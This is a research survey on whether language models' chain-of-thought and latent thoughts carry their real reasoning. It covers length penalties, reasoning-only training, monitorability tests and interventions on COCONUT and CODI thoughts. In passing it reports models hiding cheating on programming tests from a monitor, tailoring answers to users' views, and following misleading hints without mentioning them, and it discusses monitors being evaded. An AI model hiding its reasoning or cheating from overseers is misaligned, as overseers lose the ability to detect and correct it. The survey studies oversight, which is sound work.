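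Korbak and colleagues note that their argument implies only that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text. The incriminating part may not appear, and people may not understand what does. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning. As models learn to do more in a single forward pass, fewer tasks will need written steps.

The argument also depends on the architecture. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that transformers that loop their layers can perform any deterministic computation that written reasoning allows, in the same number of iterations. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) expects a related measure, opaque serial depth, to grow slowly as standard transformers get larger, but says latent reasoning could increase it greatly. The measure is designed so that ordinary reinforcement learning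 doesn't affect it, so it would not detect a private code that training had produced in the text.

### Five predictions

With these changes, the theory makes five predictions about language models.

1. *A channel with a price and a bypass falls out of use.* If a model can answer equally well from the prompt alone, a charge on reasoning should shorten the reasoning or leave text that no longer affects the answer. Researchers can check by replacing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. The prediction fails if, after long training with a charge, answers still depend on reasoning that the model does not need.

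2. *Behavior changes sharply near a threshold.* This should happen when steps are useful only together. Give the one-addition reader eleven digits, and it needs nine written sums. If one is missing, it can only guess, with a 10% chance of being right. Writing all nine raises that chance by 90 percentage points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the best choice is to write all nine when each costs less than 0.1 points, and none when each costs more. Different questions have different thresholds, so an average over many questions can still change gradually. Massoli and colleagues do find a smooth trade-off between length and accuracy, with a knee on one set of competition problems beyond which the reasoning gets worse. That counts against a single threshold for all questions. Gradual shortening on individual questions with all-or-nothing steps would count against the prediction itself.

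3. *A cap on the average allows full transmission in some cases.* An average of 500 tokens permits 5,000 on one question in ten and none on the other nine. This may even give the best accuracy, because hard questions need more steps, but it leaves an overseer with nothing to read in most cases. The prediction fails if a tighter average budget shortens the reasoning by about the same proportion on every question. Averages cause a similar problem for anyone trying to make reasoning more informative, since training can raise the average by improving reasoning that is already good. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues therefore stop rewarding further gains in roughly the most informative quarter of samples for each prompt.

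4. *A limit on the amount does not select safe content.* A charge per token treats an admission of cheating the same as filler. Massoli and colleagues instead charge more for tokens that a separate language model considers unlikely. This removes more of the filler, but an admission of cheating might also be unlikely text, and would then cost more than a routine remark. The prediction fails if limits on length or rate reliably preserve what monitors need, across behaviors that the reward ignores, with no extra term in the loss to protect it.

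5. *A schedule does not rescue a limit whose final optimum is trivial.* If skipping the reasoning gives the best score at the final charge, raising the charge slowly should only delay that outcome. This is the least certain of the five, because language habits and limited exploration could keep a model in a solution that uses its reasoning. Reasoning that stayed in use through long training at the full charge, even though skipping it would score better, would count against the prediction. Its survival at the end of a short run would not, because the channel might still be emptying.

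### Hiding information about humans

Some safety ideas rely on an information limit but don't penalize the information sent through a channel. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to answer questions honestly. The training may also reward it for predicting what a human would say, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the "instrumental policy". In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he considers withholding information about people and the training process from the model. If it can't predict humans well, it might learn to answer honestly instead.

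Christiano doubts that this would work. Things that people have made reveal how people think, so some information would almost certainly leak. The training data also reveal it, because learning to answer the questions already gives the model enough to infer how humans see the world. He compares the approach to "security through obscurity", because its safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He prefers methods that work even if the model understands humans and its own training. But hiding information does defeat his specific arguments that the problem is hard, so he might return to it if other approaches failed.

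Such a limit would also be hard to measure, according to the discussion below his post. The facts about humans are the same in every training run, so their entropy is zero. Their mutual information with the model is therefore also zero, no matter how much information about humans the model contains. A developer could instead train an adversary to extract these facts from the model's internal states. But the adversary might learn the facts itself, and its success would then not show whether the model contains them. Giving the adversary less time or computing power reduces that risk, but makes it easier for the model to obscure the information it contains.

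## What happens when written reasoning is shortened or made the only route to the answer?

Developers shorten written reasoning mainly to save computing time. A length penalty discourages long reasoning, but the model can still read the prompt while it answers, so it can bypass the reasoning. Another approach prevents this by removing the prompt before the model answers. Experiments with both approaches show that models often keep using their reasoning text under a length penalty and can stop using it even without one.

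### Charging more for surprising tokens

Massoli and colleagues use the conditional objective from the previous section, I(Y;Z|X) − β × I(X;Z), where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the answer. This objective rewards only what the reasoning adds, whereas the ordinary bottleneck objective could reward a model for copying parts of the question it can already see.

They turn this objective into a training reward in two steps.

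1. **The reward for being right.** The first term equals H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z). Training can't change H(Y|X), which depends only on the dataset, so it has to make the right answer more probable given the prompt and the reasoning. In practice, a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. **The price of the reasoning.** The exact value of I(X;Z) depends on how often each possible text occurs across all prompts, which nobody can compute. Massoli and colleagues use a frozen language model Q as the reference instead. Q sees the earlier reasoning but not the prompt, and each token costs −log Q(token), its surprisal.

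The result is

reward = correctness − β × total surprisal of the reasoning

The reward for correctness is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the practical difference is the penalty, which is proportional to the text's surprisal under Q. A token to which Q gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. A plain length penalty would be the same for both. A number copied from the question is penalized heavily because Q predicts it without access to the question. Stock phrases are penalized lightly, but the penalties add up in a long text. At the milder of the two penalty weights, 0.00005 per nat, a text with 2,000 nats of surprisal loses a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

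This penalty can exceed the information that the text carries about the prompt. The full upper bound on I(X;Z) also subtracts H(Z|X), the randomness of the reasoning for a given prompt, which Massoli and colleagues leave to the bonus for randomness that some training algorithms include. Without that term, a model that wrote the same paragraph for every question would still incur the penalty, although the paragraph would carry no information about the prompt.

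They compared this penalty with L1-Exact, which penalizes reasoning more the further its length is from a target. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training for shorter reasoning | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None | 44.8% | 6,747 |
| | L1-Exact | 39.7% | 2,334 |
| | Surprisal, small frozen model, mild | 46.3% | 5,101 |
| | Surprisal, larger frozen model | 44.7% | 3,370 |
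| DLER-7B | None | 54.4% | 2,468 |
| | L1-Exact | 51.6% | 1,847 |
| | Surprisal, mild | 54.5% | 2,076 |
| | Surprisal, strong | 52.9% | 1,640 |

On DLER-7B, the stronger surprisal penalty gave shorter reasoning and higher accuracy than L1-Exact. The comparison on DeepScaleR is harder to interpret because the reasoning lengths differ so much. Massoli and colleagues therefore also trained models with a uniform penalty per token and picked the ones whose reasoning was closest in length to that of their own models. The models trained with the surprisal penalty were 1.6 to 3.9 points more accurate, with slightly shorter reasoning.

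It also changed what the models wrote. On DeepScaleR, their text had 7.5 markers of redundancy per 1,000 tokens, compared with 12.2 for the most accurate model trained with a uniform penalty. The text lost conversational phrases and repeated checks but kept the main steps. Massoli and colleagues did not test whether an overseer could still predict the model's behavior from what remained.

### Making the text the only route

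Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the bypass. They first posted the paper in 2024, and the current version cites work from 2026. "Markovian" means that the next output depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning text. Training repeats this loop:

1. The model reads a question and writes several pieces of reasoning, each with a fixed maximum length.
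2. The program removes the question. The model sees only one piece of reasoning and gives a probability to the correct answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model does the same with its own reasoning. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities.
4. Training makes the better pieces of reasoning more likely. It also adjusts the model directly, so that it predicts the right answer better from the text it wrote.
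5. A KL penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model would write.

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question while answering. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. Each addition problem has fifteen numbers.

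| Task | Before training | Reasoning only | Reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Addition | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Closing the bypass lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but most of that came from MMLU. Without MMLU, the average gap is 1.2 points. The gap on GSM8K also depends on the training method, since a version without the direct adjustment in step 4 reached 62.2% from the reasoning alone. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement over it probably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

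### Does closing the bypass explain the greater reliance on the text?

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from either end, and measured how much worse each model's answers became. In one test, the models read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote up to 50 tokens of notes and predicted the next 100 tokens. Damaging a fifth of the notes lowered the log-probability of the right continuation by 0.24 nats more in the model that saw only the notes. Damaging all of the notes increased the difference to 0.98 nats.

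Some of this difference would appear even if both models had written identical notes, because deleting every note leaves one model with nothing to read, while the other can still read the original 200 tokens. One could test whether training also changed the reasoning by hiding the question from the second model as well, or by showing it to the first.

The question-answering tasks are more informative because they differ in how much the question alone helps. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the reasoning-only model lost when its reasoning was damaged.

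| Task | Extra loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 points |
| SVAMP | 11.2 points |
| GSM8K | 5.3 points |
| MMLU | 4.4 points |
| Addition | −1.5 points |

On addition, both models depended heavily on the text. Replacing 20% of its characters made each model lose about half of its correct answers, even though one model still had all fifteen numbers in its input. Access to the numbers helps little if the model can't add them without written steps. This fits the previous section's argument that tasks needing many serial steps keep written reasoning in use. On ARC-Challenge, a model can often answer from the question alone, so removing the question makes it depend much more on the text. Closing this bypass therefore seems to explain the extra reliance mainly on tasks where the bypass was useful.

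### What stops the text from being a copy of the answer?

If the question is removed, the model could work out the answer first and write it down, which is the full-copy extreme for a prediction task. It can't do this in the Wikipedia test, because 50 tokens of notes can't hold an arbitrary 100-token continuation. In the other tasks, the answer fits easily. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, and the model may write 50 tokens or more.

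Viteri and colleagues rely on two other obstacles. For hard problems, the model can't compute the answer while it processes the question, so it has to work it out in the text. The KL penalty also discourages private codes by penalizing unnatural text. The first argument is strong for addition, where the trained model wrote out running totals. It is weaker for ARC-Challenge, where the model may have computed the answer before it starts writing. The KL penalty doesn't help much there either, because "the answer is B" is natural text.

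As training went on, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2, a much weaker model that could hardly decode a sophisticated hidden message. This is good evidence against a private code but not against copying, because any model can read a plainly stated answer.

One result from the damage tests raises the same doubt. On ARC-Challenge, cutting text from the front produced an extra loss of 43.9 points, compared with 6.9 when cutting from the back. This could happen if the model stated its answer early and then justified it, but the figures are differences between two models and could have other causes. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the text sufficient for the answer but doesn't ensure that the text reflects how the model reached that answer.

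### Reasoning can fall out of use without a penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and puts no price on the reasoning, so one might expect the text to stay in use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzles and algorithmic tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They used two measures:

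- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning off at each token, forced an answer, and compared its probability with the probability after the full text. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.
- **Sufficiency.** They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a stronger model, with and without the question. The score is the share of cases in which that model gave the same answer both times.

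Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Yu and colleagues then trained new models to answer directly, without reasoning. Direct answering scored about 5 points higher on tasks where reasoning had ended with low scores on both measures, but reasoning scored 18 points higher where either measure was high. Models mostly stopped relying on the text on tasks they could learn without it.

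Small penalties elsewhere in training might have contributed, but they aren't needed to explain the result. If the model can get the answer from the prompt, it earns the same reward whether or not the text helps, so training doesn't push it to keep using the text. Yu and colleagues found direct evidence of this equality. When they added a reward for causal importance or sufficiency, both measures rose and accuracy stayed about the same.

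On some tasks, training had missed a better solution. For eight tasks where both scores were near zero, the model was first trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. This resembles the text autoencoders whose decoders learned to ignore the code before it became useful. However, the examples also taught the model new strategies, so it might never have found the better solution alone.

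These were small models with no earlier training in long reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found a more favorable pattern, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Rewarding only outcomes made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement then leveled off.

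### Shorter reasoning and less predictable answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the most direct test of length pressure. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with three methods, which correspond roughly to a cap, a target and a price:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts off any response at a fixed length and rewards it only if the answer is correct by then. Responses that are already short face no further pressure.
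- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes any departure from it. They tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- **A group length penalty** compares several responses to the same problem and rewards the shorter correct ones. The pressure continues however short the responses become, because one of them is nearly always the shortest.

The first measure was faithfulness, meaning how much the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Other language models made these predictions with and without the reasoning. If they were right 70% of the time without it and 80% with it, the reasoning removed a third of the errors, so the score was 33%.

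Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but shorter text did not always mean a lower score.

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The main cause was that the models became less consistent. If a model gives different answers when asked the same question several times, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

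One example is predicting diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with the 1,000-token target, it still named glucose as the main risk but predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal levels. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. This differs from posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores its channel. The model wrote new reasoning for each new answer, and the test did not measure whether the answer followed from that reasoning.

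### What a monitor can still detect

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability with a method from OpenAI's research on the topic. They added something to the prompt that might change the model's answer, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning had to judge whether it did. The score combines how often the monitor catches a real influence with how often it avoids false alarms.

The first test examined whether a model adjusted its answer to please a user whose opinions appeared in the prompt. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest texts still began by summarizing the user's views. Training never rewarded these summaries, so the result counts against the prediction that limiting length will remove information only the overseer needs.

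The second test added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the written reasoning no longer mentioned the hint. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the hint, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint as support for a conclusion it presented as its own.

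The bypass may explain why the two tests gave different results. A model that tailors advice to a user has to work out what the user's views imply, and it does some of that in the text. A hint that names a wrong answer needs no working out and can affect the answer directly from the prompt. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the drop depended more on how far training had compressed the reasoning than on its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

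The good results are also limited in scope because the models trained only on mathematics. The length pressure never acted directly on conversations with users or on medical questions, and longer training on those tasks might remove more from the written reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe conflicting results from earlier studies. MacDermott and colleagues found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found that penalizing length above a threshold reduced it in toy tasks. Penalizing the content of reasoning carries a different risk, because it can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

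Compressing reasoning can also affect behavior that has little to do with monitoring. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that compression often made models less safe, more prone to invent facts or less reliable across languages, and that the damage differed by method. Their own variant shortened reasoning by 19.3% and did much less damage.

### Recovering what compression removed

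A monitor can detect an influence from a single sentence, but an overseer may also want to follow the whole argument. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to score written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). They found high scores for several frontier models but warn that the method doesn't replace tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

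In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues used these scores to track GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, as a length penalty shortened its reasoning. They combined legibility and coverage into one score from 0 to 4.

| Benchmark | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
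| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The decline was gradual and modest, with no sudden collapse, but it was still continuing when training stopped.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. It worked less well on AIME, where it recovered 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the reduction. The reasoning could therefore become easier to follow without returning to its original length.

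Longer reasoning alone helps a monitor much less than informative reasoning does. In the previous section's experiment, where a model hid its cheating on programming tests, a monitor at first caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Training the model for informative reasoning raised that to 37.4%, with texts averaging 237 tokens. Rewarding it for length instead produced texts averaging 233 tokens, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

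### Monitorability in frontier models

OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations and added results to the system cards of models from o3 to GPT-5.4, so that others can track changes over time. Monitorability has since declined. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to its system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

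Written reasoning may become harder to monitor even without a length penalty. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better before reasoning training also performed better without written reasoning, as did models with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The first finding fits the earlier expectation that more capable models need written reasoning less.

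## Do continuous latent thoughts carry the reasoning they are meant to carry?

Written reasoning is a narrow channel, because a model has to turn each step into words before building on it. Latent reasoning removes this limit by passing continuous vectors instead of words. In several experiments, however, the model's answers hardly got worse when researchers swapped, replaced or removed the vectors. In others, mostly on arithmetic, the answers did depend on the vectors.

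### How COCONUT and CODI work

At each position in a text, the last layer of a language model produces a vector called the hidden state. Normally the model uses this vector to choose a word, and only the word becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called COCONUT ("chain of continuous thought"), which skips the word and feeds the hidden state back in. Each vector fed back this way is a latent thought. After a fixed number of latent thoughts, the model goes back to writing words and gives its answer.

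No dataset contains the correct vectors, so the model learns them in stages:

1. It first trains on questions with full written solutions.
2. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, usually one or two thoughts per step. The model has to predict the remaining steps and the answer.
3. By the last stage no written steps remain, and the model goes from the question to the thoughts to the answer.

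The loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the remaining text. It doesn't penalize information in the thoughts, and Hao and colleagues stress that it doesn't encourage the thoughts to compress the text they replace.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stages with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here a single model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher reads the question and a written solution, while the student reads the question and produces six latent thoughts. Both then process the words "The answer is:", and an extra loss term trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations at the colon. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, solved 43.7% of the GSM8K word problems with CODI, 44.1% with written reasoning and 19.1% with neither. Without the extra loss term, CODI's score fell to 24.5%.

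Shen and colleagues also leave the last step out of the teacher's solution, because that step states the answer, which the teacher could copy. Putting the step back lowered accuracy to 31.7%.

### What a vector can hold and what the answer uses

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A hidden state in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Not all of those bits are reliable, but even with 2 usable bits per number, the vector could hold 8,192 bits.

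These figures are upper limits. A model may use only a little of that capacity, and what it stores affects the answer only if later computation reads it.

COCONUT and CODI also compute their thoughts from the question without randomness, so the thoughts can add only usable information, such as results that the model could not compute in a single pass. To find out whether the thoughts add such information, researchers have to change them and see what happens to the answer.

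Hao and colleagues' own comparisons already had mixed results. Besides GSM8K, they used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that give many statements of the form "every A is a B" and ask which of two categories something belongs to. All the models in the table started from GPT-2.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct answers | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| COCONUT | 34.1% | 97.0% |
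| Same stages, a fixed pause token in place of each thought | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Latent thoughts without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, nearly all of COCONUT's advantage came from training in stages. The continuous thoughts added at most 1.5 points on that benchmark, but they added 12.5 points on GSM8K.

### Swapping thoughts between questions

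In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped models' latent thoughts between questions. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, with five latent thoughts each, and tested them on MMLU exam questions. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning between questions.

| Model | Written reasoning, before and after | Latent thoughts, before and after | Answers changed by swapping thoughts |
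|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

The thoughts had some influence on the answers. On Llama 3 8B, the swap changed almost 18% of the answers but not the accuracy, so it must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. This would be expected if the thoughts affect the answer without carrying much information about the particular question.

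The contrast with written reasoning is less clear than it looks, because text written for another question may argue for a particular option, so it can mislead the model as well as deprive it of help. Disuse of latent thoughts is also easy to find on MMLU, because many of its questions test knowledge more than multi-step reasoning, and the models had learned to use latent thoughts on a quite different task.

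### Removing thoughts on logic and arithmetic

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 models on the tasks the models had been trained on. They removed all the latent thoughts from COCONUT and CODI, and ran the same test on a control model with pause tokens.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, removed | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, removed |
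|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Both latent models relied on their thoughts for arithmetic but not for the logic puzzles. However, COCONUT's drop on arithmetic exaggerates how much the thoughts contribute. It scored 7.7% without them, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly, so part of the drop probably comes from removing something COCONUT was trained with.

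A second test avoids that problem by leaving the thoughts in place and changing their content. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question, saved its activations at the thought positions, and inserted them while the model worked on a different question. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts moved the outputs of COCONUT and CODI strongly toward the first question's answer. On the logic puzzles, it had almost no effect. The arithmetic thoughts therefore contain information specific to the question, but that information could be either intermediate steps or a finished answer.

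Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same split by stopping latent reasoning early. On two sets of logic puzzles, COCONUT and CODI nearly always reached their final answer with no latent thoughts. On arithmetic, they generally needed half to two-thirds of them. This fits the earlier prediction that a model keeps using a channel mainly on tasks that require it.

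### Replacing thoughts in a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its latent thoughts. He trained Qwen3-14B to analyze chess positions, replaced the first two of five written sections with four latent thoughts, and then rewarded the model for legal and strong moves. The table gives the share of legal moves on 100 positions.

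| What fills the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with an average or with noise made no difference, before or after reinforcement learning. Only replacing them with zeros was disastrous, probably because the model had never received such an input. The thoughts were also almost the same for every board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical direction). Kshirsagar concludes that the training improved the model's weights but did not teach it to use its thoughts.

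The model may instead have done its reasoning in the three sections of analysis it still wrote after its thoughts. When Kshirsagar replaced a third section, legal moves fell from 48% to 19%, which suggests that the model relied heavily on the written text. There may also have been little reasoning for the thoughts to carry, since the model found the best move only about 10% of the time at every stage. All of the results come from a single training run.

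A mathematics model gave a different result. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, a 2026 paper, describes Switch, which moves between text and latent thoughts. Switch solved 79.3% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while COCONUT solved 46.6% with the same base model. Kshirsagar reports that on problems Switch had solved using latent steps, random vectors lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19, and zeros lowered it by 66.7. Accuracy started at 100% because only solved problems were included, so any change to an answer counted as a loss. In the chess test, a disturbance could also correct a wrong answer, which may account for some of the disagreement.

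### Fading gradients and drifting representations

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) examined why latent thoughts fail when the loss covers only the final answer. When they trained GPT-2 on an enlarged version of GSM8K, the gradient was concentrated on the first of six thoughts, and the other five received very little. The hidden states also drifted away from the region that represents written reasoning steps, because nothing in the loss kept them there.

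The first thought got the strongest gradient in this experiment, even though it is furthest from the answer and was the one Shen and colleagues had worried about. So the gradient does not simply fade with distance. It seems more likely that the model has learned to use one thought and ignore the rest, in which case the weak gradients on the others are partly a result of disuse as well as a cause of it.

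Chen and colleagues then tested two kinds of extra supervision. The first, COCONUT's staged training, makes the thoughts predict the next written steps. The second ties each thought to the step it replaces. A rigid version of the second penalizes the distance between the thought and the average word vector of that step. A looser version trains a small decoder to write out the step from the thought.

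| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 18.7% |
| Latent thoughts, answer-only loss (better of two versions) | 18.3% |
| Staged training | 31.2% |
| Staged training and matching a fixed vector | 23.2% |
| Staged training and reconstructing the text, one vector per step | 34.9% |
| Staged training and reconstructing the text, two vectors per step | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | 43.1% |

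Reconstruction without the stages didn't help, reaching only 18.2%. Staged training depended on clearing the optimizer's memory of past gradients at each stage, and reached only 24.7% when this step was skipped.

Chen and colleagues also trained a separate probe to recover the written steps from each finished model's thoughts. The models whose steps were easier to recover were more accurate, and they conclude that the information kept in the thoughts strictly limits reasoning ability. The evidence is too weak to establish a strict limit, because the best model had trained on almost the same task as the probe, so its steps would have been easy to recover even if its answers did not come from its thoughts. The comparison also covers only one small model and one kind of problem.

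### Disuse without a penalty

An ignored latent thought looks like posterior collapse, but the losses in these experiments do not penalize information in the thoughts. COCONUT also adds no noise to its thoughts, so a model could copy the whole question into them without penalty.

Unlike a collapsed code, which contains no information, an ignored thought may still hold a good deal of information about the question that the decoder doesn't need. The chess model comes closest to a true collapse because its thoughts barely varied between boards, but this happened without a penalty.

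Both failures often involve the fading gradients described earlier and a bypass, which here is the question itself. So if a developer adds a rate penalty to latent thoughts and then finds that they don't affect the model's answers, the penalty may not be the reason. To find out, the developer would have to train the same model without the penalty and check whether the thoughts affect its answers.

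### Reading the thoughts

People can sometimes read latent thoughts by treating each one as an ordinary hidden state and listing the words it would most likely produce. Shen and colleagues did this for problems that CODI had solved, and found the correct intermediate results among the top five words in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% of those with three.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions, with every step in a possible order, and found one in 93% of the problems COCONUT solved correctly and 71% of those CODI solved correctly. Solutions taken from other problems appeared in at most 7% of cases, so the method wasn't just finding numbers by chance. These figures count any number in the question as found. Without that allowance, CODI's figure falls to 8%.

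The method has a serious gap for an overseer because it needs a correct solution to look for, so it can't discover reasoning that nobody expected. An overseer would also most want an explanation for wrong answers, but the method found correct solutions in only 36% of COCONUT's wrong answers and 24% of CODI's.

Decoding intermediate results from a model's latent thoughts doesn't prove that its reasoning depends on the vectors passed between them. Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate results more often from their pause-token model than from CODI, although the pause-token model passes no vectors from one thought to the next. The decoded results show that a model computes something at those positions, but it may be able to do so without latent feedback.

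Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make a stronger case that the thoughts matter. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, a linear map could turn latent thoughts into close matches for the hidden states of written reasoning steps. Small edits to an early thought, meant to move the model toward the correct answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers.

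Their other interventions had much less effect. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of answers, and inserting another problem's thoughts changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. Chang and colleagues still see a transfer of "reasoning plans", because the inserted thoughts favored the other problem's answer more often than inserted text did, though in only 48.3% of cases. The edits show that a well-chosen change to a thought can steer the model, but not that the model's own thoughts normally do so. Aswal and colleagues found something similar on logic puzzles, where removing COCONUT's thoughts had no effect but greatly amplifying certain directions in them changed its answers.

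### Would narrower thoughts be safer?

Giving the latent thoughts fewer dimensions, adding noise to them or penalizing their information rate would probably do very little to limit hidden reasoning on tasks like the logic puzzles. The model already reaches its answer without the thoughts, in layers that these limits don't touch. An overseer who saw a nearly empty channel might wrongly conclude that the model was doing little hidden reasoning.

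The limit would have to be very tight to matter for arithmetic. A step such as "5 × 8 = 40" takes about six tokens, or less than 100 bits. A GPT-2 hidden state has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each is 12,288 bits, so a designer would have to remove more than 99% of that capacity to bring a thought down to the size of the text. Nominal capacity is also a poor guide to how many vectors the model needs. One vector has room for a hundred copies of the written step, but Chen and colleagues got better results with two, perhaps because a second vector also gives the model another pass through its layers.

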